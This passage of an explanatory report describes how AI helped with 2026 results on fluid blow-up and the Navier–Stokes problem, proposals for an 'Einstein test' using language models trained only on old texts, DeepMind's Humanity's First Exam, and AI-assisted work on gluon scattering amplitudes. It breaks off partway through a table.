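The profile Φ is a fixed shape, and the number λ sets how fast it shrinks as t approaches 1. Substituting this form into the fluid equations removes time from them, so only Φ and λ remain to be found.

For example, substituting x = c/(1 − t) into the simple equation dx/dt = x² gives c = c², because the factors of (1 − t) cancel. The solutions are c = 1, for which x blows up at t = 1, and c = 0, for which x stays at zero.

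For a fluid, the unknown is a whole function, so the researchers represented it with a physics-informed neural network. Such a network needs no measurements. Instead, a computer substitutes the network's output into the equations at thousands of sample points and calculates the residual, the amount by which the two sides differ. Training minimizes the squares of the residuals. The researchers also had to set the profile's value at one location, because otherwise the network would converge to the useless solution of zero everywhere.

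The equations therefore supplied both the data and the objective function, two of Hassabis's three conditions for a suitable problem. People still contributed a lot of mathematics. They built the profile's symmetries and its behaviour at large distances into the network, looked for further regularities in the first results, and then built those in too.

#### How precise the solutions were

The team studied three simplified systems. Of these, the Boussinesq equations are the closest to the full problem, because next to a wall they behave almost exactly like the three-dimensional Euler equations for flow that is symmetric around an axis.

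| Equations | Solutions | Largest residual |
|---|---|---|
| Córdoba–Córdoba–Fontelos (CCF), a one-dimensional model | Stable and first unstable | About 10⁻¹³ |
| CCF | Second unstable | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Incompressible porous media (IPM), for flow through soil or rock | Stable and three unstable | 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| Boussinesq, with a wall | Stable and three unstable | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

Earlier networks had typically reached errors of about 10⁻³. In *Discovering new solutions to century-old problems in fluid dynamics* (2025), Wang and Blackwell, two of the researchers, compared their largest errors to predicting the Earth's diameter within a few centimetres. This slightly overstates the accuracy of the Boussinesq results, since 10⁻⁷ of the Earth's diameter is more than a metre.

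The networks were tiny, with at most tens of thousands of adjustable numbers, so the researchers could use a training method that accounts for how all those numbers interact. This method reached residuals of 10⁻⁸ in about three hours on one graphics chip. For the most precise solutions, they trained a second network to correct the errors of the first. For the CCF model, this reduced the residual to the level of the computer's rounding errors.

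Precision matters because a numerical solution is not a proof. In the simple equation, c = 0.999 makes c² − c slightly negative and c = 1.001 makes it slightly positive, so an exact solution must lie between them. A computer-assisted proof does something similar for functions. In a simplified version, let ε be the residual, and suppose that mathematicians can show that the equations magnify errors by at most a factor K. An exact solution lies within a distance e of the approximate one if

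K × (ε + e²) ≤ e

This condition has a solution for e only if the residual ε is at most 1/(4K²). That limit is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ if K is 1,000 and 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ if K is a million. In the second case, an approximation that merely looks perfect on a graph would not be accurate enough.

The 2025 paper contained no proof of blow-up, and the walls and the missing viscosity kept its fluids well short of the prize problem. But the researchers found a pattern that might help. For the n-th unstable solution of the Boussinesq equations, λ is close to

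1 + 1/(1.4187n + 1.0863)

This gives later researchers a starting value for the next search, about 1.15 for n = 4. More unstable solutions have a smaller λ, and a faster blow-up is harder for friction to stop. In the CCF model, the first unstable solution suggests that blow-up survives friction of strength up to 0.62, and the second raises that limit to 0.68. On the same scale, ordinary viscosity is 2. Two months later, *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks* (2025) confirmed a fourth unstable solution for porous media.

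### September 2026: blow-up under an outside force

The prize problem was solved with a different method, which two mathematicians in Madrid had developed without AI. In June 2026, Howlett (2026) still reported in *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* that new results challenged AI's promise on the problem and suggested a more human approach. Within three months, AI was being used to pursue that approach.

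Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa let an outside force f act on the fluid. Without a further condition, this would make the problem trivial, because anyone could write down a flow that blows up and define f as whatever makes the equation balance. For example, x = 1/(1 − t) solves dx/dt = −x + f if f = 1/(1 − t)² + 1/(1 − t), but then the force also becomes infinite at t = 1. The challenge is to make the speed infinite while the force stays smooth.

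Terence Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explained how Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa approached the problem. They start with a smooth flow and add a small, much finer ripple shortly before the blow-up time. The ripple must almost satisfy the equations by itself, so that it needs very little extra force. In a separate post, Tao (2026) added that the larger flow amplifies the ripple exponentially, while the ripple hardly disturbs the larger flow. Once the ripple dominates, it serves as the base for an even finer one. After infinitely many layers, the speed is infinite, but the small forces can add up to a rough force. The remaining obstacle was removing that roughness.

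Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, did this for the Euler equations with a great deal of help from AI and announced their proof on 7 September. Tao thought extending the method to Navier–Stokes looked very feasible in the near future, and OpenAI announced a proof the next day.

#### How OpenAI's agents found the proof

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the search. After hearing rumours on 1 September that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, the company set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones. The agents ran on a model more capable than any OpenAI had released. Some groups tried to prove that fluid flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down.

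OpenAI also gave the agents easier problems. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to prove that the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force, a result the company published as *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation*. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. They also used another AI system to collect the best ideas from each group of agents and pass them to the others.

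A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents had started. The proof took them 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. Another model then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost of the whole effort at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

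Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of his and Alpöge's progress and adopted their method, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. OpenAI denies seeing their work before they released it, but says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

#### The shrinking vortex

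The theorem in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* holds for every positive viscosity. The fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it in a limited region, and its speed becomes infinite at t = 1 while its total energy stays finite.

The flow is a vortex that gets thinner and faster. Fluid spirals in towards the axis, spinning faster as it approaches, like a skater pulling in their arms. It then escapes up and down along the axis, which makes room for more. If τ is the time left before the blow-up and h is a small fixed number below 0.01, then

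- the radius of the core shrinks like τ^(1/2)
- its length shrinks like τ^(1/2 − h)
- its top speed grows like τ^(−1/2 − h)

When τ has fallen to a millionth of its earlier value, the core is a thousandth as wide and the fluid moves a little over a thousand times as fast. The energy in the core is proportional to its volume times the speed squared, which scales as τ^(1/2 − 3h), so the energy shrinks towards zero even as the speed becomes infinite.

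Joining the core to the calmer fluid around it would, on its own, require an infinite outside force. To avoid this, OpenAI's agents placed rapidly oscillating pulses in a ring around the core. A tiny outside force starts each pulse, which then grows by taking energy from the vortex until viscosity damps it. The pulses carry momentum in and out in the amounts needed to cancel the infinite part of the force. As in Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work, a large flow amplifies carefully placed fine ripples.

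On 11 September, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as "apparently" settled and the prize process as "deliberately unhurried". OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

### November 2026: blow-up without an outside force

The vortex in OpenAI's September proof needs an outside force, so the proof did not establish that a viscous fluid can blow up on its own. Alpöge and Buckmaster proved in November that it can. With Matei Coiculescu, they also proved that a fluid governed by the Euler equations can blow up on its own, which OpenAI's agents had already proved in September by a different method. Both November proofs relied heavily on AI and have Lean versions.

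Tao (2026) summarised the method for Navier–Stokes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The mathematicians first built an approximate solution numerically, then used rigorous perturbation theory to show that an exact solution lies nearby. Tao called this one of the expected paths to the result. DeepMind's paper, which Buckmaster co-wrote, was preparation for the same two-step plan. DeepMind's own solutions could not serve as the starting point because they are solutions to simpler equations.

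The approximate solution is discretely self-similar, so it repeats its shape only at certain magnifications. If the magnification is 2, for example, the flow satisfies

u(x, τ) = 2 × u(2x, 4τ)

The same pattern returns at half the size and twice the speed each time three-quarters of the remaining time has passed, but it can change shape in between. An ordinary self-similar flow, like those DeepMind looked for, keeps its shape the whole time.

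*Stable Singularity of the Euler Equations on R^3 without forcing* (Anima on AI, 2026) had reported in September that a neural network could supply the first step for the Euler equations with no wall or outside force. The title refers to a stable singularity, and DeepMind's researchers had not expected one to exist in this setting.

### What physics learned

The Navier–Stokes equations treat a fluid as continuous at every scale, but real fluids consist of molecules. When the equations give an infinite speed, they no longer describe the fluid. OpenAI wrote that one would then have to track individual particles.

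A rough calculation shows how early this would happen in water. Leaving out constants and the small number h, the core of OpenAI's vortex has a width of √(ντ) and a speed of √(ν/τ). The viscosity of water is about 10⁻⁶ square metres per second. When the core is a nanometre wide, a trillionth of a second remains before the singularity and the speed is about 1,000 metres per second. The core is then only a few water molecules across, too small to treat the water as a continuous fluid. The speed is also close enough to the speed of sound in water, about 1,500 metres per second, that the density would no longer stay constant. At least two of the equations' assumptions would therefore have failed before the singularity.

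In Physics World's *Neural networks discover unstable singularities in fluid systems*, Pedram Hassanzadeh, a fluid dynamics researcher at the University of Chicago, made a similar point about DeepMind's work. He said a singularity "tells you that there is some physics that is missing". In the Euler equations, the missing physics is viscosity. He thought Navier–Stokes was the bigger question, because those equations represent everything for people in his field.

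By that standard, physicists learned something from the 2026 proofs that they could not have taken for granted. Viscosity does not always keep the flow smooth, so the equations can break down. But physicists had already known for more than a century that fluids are made of molecules, which the equations leave out. The proofs don't correct any weather forecast or aircraft design, and Quanta Magazine reported that they have no immediate practical consequences.

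*Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (2026), a set of lecture notes, distinguishes a singularity after which the equations still determine a single future from one after which several futures are possible. This distinction may matter more for prediction than whether singularities form, because in the second case knowing the flow exactly at the start would not be enough to predict it. A proof that singularities form does not settle which case is right.

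#### Did the proofs bring understanding?

Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that mathematicians thought they had learned little from the solution. Tao had written in September that solving such problems is "only a proxy goal" for mathematical understanding. Without that understanding, he thought, even the Navier–Stokes problem matters far less than the popular media suggest. Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled, but called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

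"Learned nothing" was too harsh even then. OpenAI's write-up explains physically why the vortex speeds up and what the pulses do, and a mathematician can learn from that. But the explanation fills a few pages of a paper more than 160 pages long, and specialists need time to separate the new ideas in the rest from the routine calculation.

The November proofs have the same problem to different degrees. Tao ranked them by how well people understood them. The Euler proof came first, as a paper people can read. The Navier–Stokes paper came second. It is "technically human-readable" and its strategy is broadly clear, but it still needs a proper write-up. Alpöge's proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, came last. An internal AI model had produced it as an enormous Lean file with no written argument, so a program can confirm that the proof is correct before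 anybody knows why it works.

### Checking a proof and testing a theory

Lean gives AI an easy and reliable way to check whether an answer is right, which fundamental physics lacks. OpenAI's agents could try thousands of ideas because a wrong one wasted only computing time. This fits Hassabis's view that mathematics is easier to automate than natural science.

People still have to check that the statement in Lean is the one they meant to prove. If somebody forgot to require a smooth force, for instance, Lean would accept the trivial blow-up in which the force also becomes infinite. But a theorem's statement is usually much shorter than its proof, so checking the statement is far less work than checking every step of the proof.

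A theory of nature must also agree with observation. The Euler and Navier–Stokes equations are both legitimate mathematics, and Lean can check theorems about either. Under the Euler equations, water could flow steadily through a level pipe of constant width with no drop in pressure. In a real pipe the pressure falls, which is why water companies need pumps. The drop had to be found by observing real pipes, because the mathematics of a frictionless fluid contains no error for Lean to detect.

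OpenAI's theorem has the same limit. It holds for every positive viscosity, so it applies to water, honey and imaginary fluids. No proof could supply the viscosity of water, which comes from measurement.

Mathematics advanced first because all the work, from idea to confirmed result, could happen on computers. A program could check the derivations in an AI-assisted paper on quantum gravity as strictly as it checked OpenAI's vortex, but the paper's claims about the universe would still need experimental tests.

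The fluid results also fall short of what Hassabis wants from AGI. People had posed the question the agents answered, written down the equations and largely developed the strategy. To match Navier and Stokes, a system would have to work out the equations from the behaviour of real fluids.

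## The Einstein test: rediscovering relativity from old texts

Hassabis has proposed an Einstein test, in which a system must rediscover one of Einstein's theories using only knowledge that predates it. Several teams have since trained language models on old texts, some with this test in mind. The models are small, and the best-known attempt to rediscover relativity mostly failed.

The cutoff date differs between accounts of the test. In the Dædalus conversation with Hassabis and Manyika, the cutoff is 1910 and the target is general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis added, "For now, the answer is clearly no." According to 张's *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), he moved the cutoff to 1911 at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. 虎嗅网's *给 AI 一个 1901 年的世界，它能发明相对论吗？* (2026) describes another version, in which the cutoff is 1901 and the target is special relativity, published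 in 1905.

Special relativity assumes that everyone moving at a steady speed finds the same laws of physics and measures the same speed of light. Time and length must therefore depend on the observer's motion. General relativity extends the theory to gravity.

In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose keeping the target discovery secret so that developers can't tune their system for relativity. Developers first submit their system's design and training method. An expert committee then picks a historical breakthrough, and the system gets a curated dataset of everything known up to that point. Somebody still has to assemble a clean dataset, which is hard even for a discovery as well documented as Einstein's.

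### What Einstein had to work with

By 1901, physicists knew that Newton's mechanics, in which speeds add up, conflicted with Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism, which give light a fixed speed. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance that supposedly carried light, and found no sign of it. Many physicists kept the ether anyway, as Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through the ether shrink just enough to hide the effect of their motion.

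Lorentz's shrinking factor is √(1 − v²/c²), where v is the object's speed and c is the speed of light. At 60% of the speed of light it is 0.8, so a metre rule would shrink to 80 centimetres. Einstein's theory has the same factor but no ether or universal time. A system could therefore get the right formula from old texts without discovering relativity.

The 1911 version gives the system more help because Einstein had already published his equivalence principle, according to which a person in a closed box cannot tell whether gravity is pulling them down or the box is accelerating upwards. Galileo Unbound's *The Light in Einstein's Elevator* explains that in 1907 he used the principle to work out how gravity slows clocks and bends light. His work did not yet include the curvature of space. Eos, a magazine about Earth and space science, reports that in a 1911 paper he let the speed of light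 vary with gravity, an idea he later abandoned.

The missing curvature makes a measurable difference. For light that just grazes the Sun, which has mass M and radius R, the equivalence principle alone gives a bend of

2GM / (Rc²) ≈ 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ radians ≈ 0.87 arcseconds

where G is the gravitational constant and an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. Curved space doubles this to 1.75 arcseconds.

The mathematics of curved spaces was also available. Bernhard Riemann had developed the geometry in the 1850s, and Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita had published a method for calculating with it by 1901. A system with a 1911 cutoff would have to connect that mathematics to gravity and then find the equations that relate curvature to matter. It took Einstein until November 1915 to do this, with mathematical help from his friend Marcel Grossmann.

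### Checking an answer against Mercury

Mercury's elliptical orbit slowly turns, so its closest point to the Sun, the perihelion, shifts slightly with each revolution. The pull of the other planets explains most of this. By the end of the 19th century, astronomers knew that a little over 40 arcseconds a century remained unexplained, and some attributed it to an undiscovered planet. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) lists this anomaly among Einstein's starting points.

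General relativity gives the extra shift per orbit as

6πGM / (a(1 − e²)c²)

Here a is half the length of the ellipse, 5.79 × 10¹⁰ metres for Mercury, and e measures how stretched the ellipse is, 0.206 for Mercury. For the Sun, GM is 1.327 × 10²⁰ m³/s². The calculation is then:

- per orbit: (2.50 × 10²¹) / (4.98 × 10²⁷) ≈ 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ radians, or about 0.1035 arcseconds
- per century: 0.1035 × 415 orbits ≈ 43 arcseconds

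At that rate, the extra shift would take about three million years to complete a full circle.

The result is easy to check, but it is a weak test on its own because the unexplained shift was already in the old texts. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall pointed out that gravity would account for Mercury's shift if it weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. With an exponent of 2 + δ, the perihelion shifts by πδ per orbit, and π × 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ is again about 5.0 × 10⁻⁷. Hall had chosen the exponent to fit the observed shift. In 1898 Paul Gerber, a German schoolteacher, published a formula equivalent to Einstein's, based on an argument that physicists later rejected. A model trained on German journals could repeat Gerber's formula from memory.

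The bending of starlight is a better test. Astronomers first measured it in 1919, so no text from before the cutoff contains the observed value.

### Why a modern model can't take the test

The cheapest way to run the test would be to take an existing model and disguise the question. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows why this is unreliable. The researchers used five episodes, two of which they had invented. For each episode, they gave an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) two candidate explanations and asked which one reinterpreted the facts. With the real names, the model was right in 87% of 60 trials. When the researchers renamed everything, it got 48%, about the same as guessing.

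Relativity was the exception. The model chose it over Lorentz's ether every time, even without names, because the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) is recognisable whatever the letters stand for. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues) also turns landmark discoveries into puzzles without their usual terminology, so models may recognise those discoveries too. A fair test for relativity needs a model trained from scratch on old texts.

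### Too little text

Researchers call these vintage language models. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents a collection of Polish texts from before 1918 and models trained on it, and gives the sizes of two other models, Ranke-4B and TypewriterLM. The independent researcher Michael Hla made GPT-1900 and GPT-1905. The largest model in the table is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released in April (*Introducing talkie*, 2026).

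| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 22 billion tokens |
| GPT-1905 | 3.29 billion | 1905 | About 40 billion tokens |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 1913 to 1946, in several versions | 80 billion tokens |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 54 billion tokens |
| talkie | 13 billion | End of 1930 | 260 billion tokens |

Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times as many as talkie and 375 times as many as GPT-1905. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. A 1911 cutoff would leave less. There isn't enough old text to build a model comparable to the most capable kind of AI, so the pure form of the test can't yet reveal much about that kind.

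The models also learned from the wrong kind of text. *GPT-1905* was trained on English books and American newspapers, and talkie's makers used mainly English sources because they needed to check the text. Einstein published in German, as did many of the physicists he was answering. A model trained only on English could miss the equivalence principle even with a 1911 cutoff.

Scanning errors make some of the remaining text less useful for training. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, models trained on conventional scans achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI scanning software is more accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts, which the model must not see.

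Developers could make up for some of the shortage with mathematics, since a computer can generate problems that don't mention physics and check the answers. But choosing to train the system in the geometry of curved spaces would give it a large hint.

### Later knowledge gets in

Old documents can contain newer text, such as a library's stamp or catalogue number or an editor's introduction, and databases sometimes list the wrong date. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes rules for removing library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details, and acknowledges that removing every leak is still difficult.

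Talkie's makers trained a filter to find anachronisms, but an earlier, smaller version still showed knowledge of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter version shows knowledge of some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, although its training texts were supposed to end in 1930. According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the training data for Hla's standard base model also included some text from after its cutoff, 1900, so Hla trained a cleaner model as well.

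An editor's footnote about curved space, in a reprint of a 19th-century geometry book, could decide the result of a physics test, while a stray reference to the United Nations would hardly matter. Anyone who announces a pass will have to search the training text for such passages, and hints that don't use modern terms will be the hardest to find.

Modern knowledge can also leak in after the main training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions. Levine and colleagues took their first examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate talkie's answers, and added conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this makes talkie's behaviour more modern; the smaller version, for example, wrote listicles afterwards.

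### How much help is allowed, and who marks the answer?

Someone who knows the answer can give it away by choosing the question. A physicist in 1911 had hundreds of small discrepancies to consider, and no examiner to point out that the one in Mercury's orbit mattered. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes how Hla trained one version of GPT-1900 on experimental results that contradicted 19th-century physics, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Choosing these puzzles makes sense if you already know that they led to quantum theory.

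Marking can leak information too. If a system produces a million theories and a modern physicist picks the best, the physicist has supplied about 20 bits of information, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. Training on a modern judge's ratings can supply far more. A stricter test would make the system choose its own best theory and submit only that one.

Partial answers are harder to mark. In 1913, Einstein and Grossmann had a theory that already used curved space and time, but it gave only about 18 of Mercury's 43 arcseconds. A marker who looked only at the number would fail it, although it was most of the way to general relativity. An answer can also reach the right equations through a wrong mechanism. Shalyt and colleagues point out that Maxwell first reached his theory of fields by imagining a mechanism of "molecular vortices", which he later dropped while keeping the equations.

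*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* separates the work into finding a regularity, putting it in usable form, making predictions and reviewing the result, and tests each step separately. Scoring each step would be more informative than a single pass or fail. 张 reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants AI theories judged on simplicity and how much they explain as well as on accuracy. By those standards Hall's law would rank below general relativity, even though both fit Mercury's orbit.

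### What the first attempts produced

Hla made the most direct attempt in his project Machina Mirabilis. He wanted a model trained only on texts from before 1900 to arrive at quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. According to 张, summarising a report in Nature, Hla described observations such as the photoelectric effect to the model and gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator. The thought experiment is a generous hint because it contains most of the equivalence principle.

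In one answer about the photoelectric effect, the model suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. It did not develop the idea, and most of its answers failed. They sounded like physics of the period but showed little grasp of how the phenomena were related. One good sentence among many bad ones is weak evidence of discovery, particularly when the reader knows what to look for. The failures are also weak evidence, since a model of this size struggles with far easier reasoning.

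Levine and colleagues mention the 1911 test as a motivation but do not report attempting it. They tested whether models trained on texts from before 1931 could learn to write programs in Python, a modern programming language, from a few examples. The models solved only problems that needed a one-line answer or a small change to an example. In the best case, given a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Performance improved slowly with model size. So talkie can go slightly beyond its training texts, but inverting a simple rule is far easier than developing a theory of gravity.

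Mullainathan and colleagues tried an easier problem that involved no old texts. They trained a model of orbital motion on many simulated planetary systems, all of which obeyed Newton's law of gravity, and looked for that law in what it had learned. The model had picked up some regularities, but it produced a different, wrong law for each system. Since it had plenty of data and only one simple law to find, the result suggests that more old text alone might not be enough, at least for models trained this way.

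### Does text alone leave something out?

Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that, in principle, a language model cannot pass the Einstein test. Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a known rule to a case, induction finds a rule from many cases, and abduction invents a new explanation. AI is good at induction and rapidly improving at deduction, but Zahavy thinks language models lack a mechanism for abduction.

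Zahavy uses general relativity as an example because little data pointed to it. As *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) summarises the argument, Newton's theory faced no decisive crisis when Einstein began, so a system that only looked for a shorter description of the data would have had little reason to replace it. Einstein started by imagining what a falling person would feel. Zahavy therefore proposes connecting language models to world models, which are AI systems that simulate a physical environment.

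The argument applies better to some versions of the test than to others. The equivalence principle was in print by 1911, so a system given German texts up to that year would not have to make the leap from falling bodies to the principle. Zahavy accepts that a language model could plausibly do the deduction from Einstein's assumptions. By this reasoning, the test would be much harder with a 1906 cutoff. However, treating gravity as curvature was arguably a second leap, which took Einstein several more years.

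Zahavy's case also relies on how Einstein discovered general relativity, but another thinker might reach the same theory by a different route. Some physicists later derived its equations by starting from a particle that carries gravity, without imagining a falling elevator. A system with no physical experience might take a more mathematical route like this one.

### What a pass or a fail would mean

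A clean pass would be strong evidence that a machine can create an original theory, and it would refute the view that text can never be enough. It would be weaker evidence about how the system would do on quantum gravity. The test's organisers know that an answer exists, that the evidence available in 1911 was enough to find it, and that one person found it in about four years. Nobody knows any of these things about quantum gravity. Astronomers could also check general relativity soon after it was proposed.

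One pass could be luck, especially if many teams try. Hassabis told Manyika that he would want several examples of new physics or important conjectures before considering a system a candidate for AGI. He also asked whether an AI could invent a game as elegant as Go. That test has the advantage that no old text contains the answer.

A failure is harder to interpret, because it could mean a lack of originality, too little text or too small a network. Comparing the model with a "modern twin" can help separate these causes. Talkie's makers trained such a twin, with the same design, on text from the web. Talkie does worse than its twin on tests of knowledge, and leaving out questions that someone in 1930 couldn't have answered roughly halves the gap. The same comparison would work for relativity. If the twin was trained on modern textbooks and still can't calculate Mercury's shift, we can't infer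 anything about creativity from the old model's failure.

Smaller discoveries would also be useful tests. Levine and colleagues suggest inventions from soon after talkie's cutoff, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation. Researchers would learn far more from a model that could reinvent many of these but not general relativity than from one that failed at everything.

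The shortage of text only partly excuses GPT-1905's performance. If Einstein had read for eight hours every day at 200 words a minute for 25 years, he would have read fewer than 900 million words. GPT-1905 was trained on about 30 times as many. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Einstein also had a body, teachers and years of practice at solving problems. But Hassabis defines AGI by what human minds can do, and they can learn from relatively little text.

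Few human physicists would pass the test either. Several others were working on gravity between 1911 and 1915, but only David Hilbert came close to Einstein's final equations, and he had heard Einstein lecture on the subject. A system that fails the test could still be better at physics than most people with a doctorate in it.

### Consistency and Humanity's First Exam

Hassabis's second requirement for AGI is that its abilities should be consistent. He told Manyika that current systems can solve difficult Olympiad problems and then make mistakes in elementary mathematics if someone rephrases the question. He said a human mathematician would not be so uneven.

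Google DeepMind released a test of this kind, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), on 24 November 2026. It has 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the test-taker looks at a picture of coffee mugs and counts those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, they name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four, with an original and three variations (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

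The top five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. But when they had to get four out of four right within a family, their scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4%, averaging 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score. The weakest model's score was about 80 percentage points lower when it needed four correct answers instead of at least one.

Simple arithmetic explains much of the drop for the best models. If each answer has a 98% chance of being right and errors are independent, four answers in a row are all right 0.98⁴ ≈ 92% of the time. At 97%, it is about 89%. The leading models therefore seem to have a small error rate that adds up, rather than a separate problem with consistency. But a 100-step derivation, with each step 98% reliable, would be entirely correct only 13% of the time unless something caught the mistakes.

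The exam probably makes models look less reliable than they are in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and they chose questions where a mistake would look absurd. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the company is also offering $50,000 in prizes to people who find more tasks that the leading models fail.

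Visual questions produced 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with these than with text questions. The exam is therefore a better guide to a model's visual skills, such as reading a neon sign, than to its ability to do the algebra of curved space. A system that miscounts mugs in an image could still produce a correct theory of gravity. Physicists would want that theory even though the system would not be AGI as Hassabis defines it.

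## AI-assisted papers on quantum gravity and particle physics in 2026

Three physics papers from 2026 come closer to what Hassabis wants from AGI than AlphaFold or the fusion controllers do. In each, physicists worked with OpenAI's language models on a question about the basic laws of nature. The first corrects an old belief about how gluons scatter, the second proposes an exact definition of the Standard Model, and the third proposes a quantum theory of gravity. Each paper makes a bigger claim than the one before, with weaker evidence. Each has an author who worked for OpenAI or was a visiting scientist there, so the company had an interest in all three.

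### The gluon amplitude that was supposed to be zero

Gluons carry the strong force, which holds protons together. To predict what gluons do when they collide, physicists calculate a scattering amplitude, a number whose squared size gives the probability of a particular outcome. They usually find it by adding up Feynman diagrams, each of which shows one way the collision could happen. The simplest are tree diagrams, which have no closed loops.

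The number of diagrams grows faster than exponentially with the number of gluons, but their sum is often surprisingly simple. A gluon's helicity is plus or minus, depending on which way it spins around its direction of travel. In 1986, Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor wrote down a one-term formula for tree amplitudes with two minus gluons and any number of plus gluons. Physicists often presumed that tree amplitudes with four or more gluons were zero if only one gluon was minus.

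Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) explain in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* why these amplitudes were thought to be zero. Each gluon has a polarisation vector, which describes how its field oscillates. An amplitude is a single number, so each polarisation has to be multiplied by another vector, either a polarisation or a momentum. With one minus gluon, physicists can choose the polarisations so that any two of them multiply to zero. A term can then be nonzero only if every polarisation is multiplied by a momentum, but a tree diagram with n gluons has at most n − 2 momenta. Six gluons, for example, have six polarisations and at most four momenta, so every term is zero.

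The argument has a gap because its choice of polarisations sometimes requires dividing by zero. Physicists write a gluon's momentum as a product of two pairs of numbers. The division by zero occurs if all the gluons have the same first pair, apart from an overall factor, a condition that Guevara and colleagues call "half-collinear". In ordinary spacetime the first pair determines the second, so such gluons would all travel in the same direction. The two pairs are independent in Klein space, a hypothetical spacetime with two dimensions of time and two of space. The gluons can then share the first pair but differ in the second, and the amplitude need not be zero.

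### Guessing the formula and proving it

Guevara and colleagues derived a step-by-step rule, equivalent to adding up the diagrams, that gives the amplitude for any number of gluons. The formulas grew quickly, from two terms for four gluons to eight for five and 32 for six. They looked at a special case in which one minus gluon comes in and all the plus gluons go out. In that case, the 32 terms for six gluons reduced to a product of four short factors, and the formulas for fewer gluons followed the same pattern.

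GPT-5.2 Pro, a model that OpenAI had already released, guessed the formula for any number of gluons. To write it simply, give each outgoing gluon a a positive frequency and a number z_a for its direction. Let Z be the average of all the z's, weighted by frequency, and let Z_m be the average from gluon 2 up to gluon m. (Gluon 1 is the incoming one.) Apart from some standard factors, the amplitude is the product, for m = 2 up to n − 1, of

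½ × [sign(z_m − z_(m+1)) + sign(Z_m − Z)]

Each factor is 1 or −1 if the two signs agree and 0 if they don't, so the whole amplitude is always 1, −1 or 0. Take three outgoing gluons with equal frequencies and directions 0, 1 and 3, whose average is 4/3. The amplitude depends on their order:

| Directions in order | First factor | Second factor | Amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
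| 1, 3, 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
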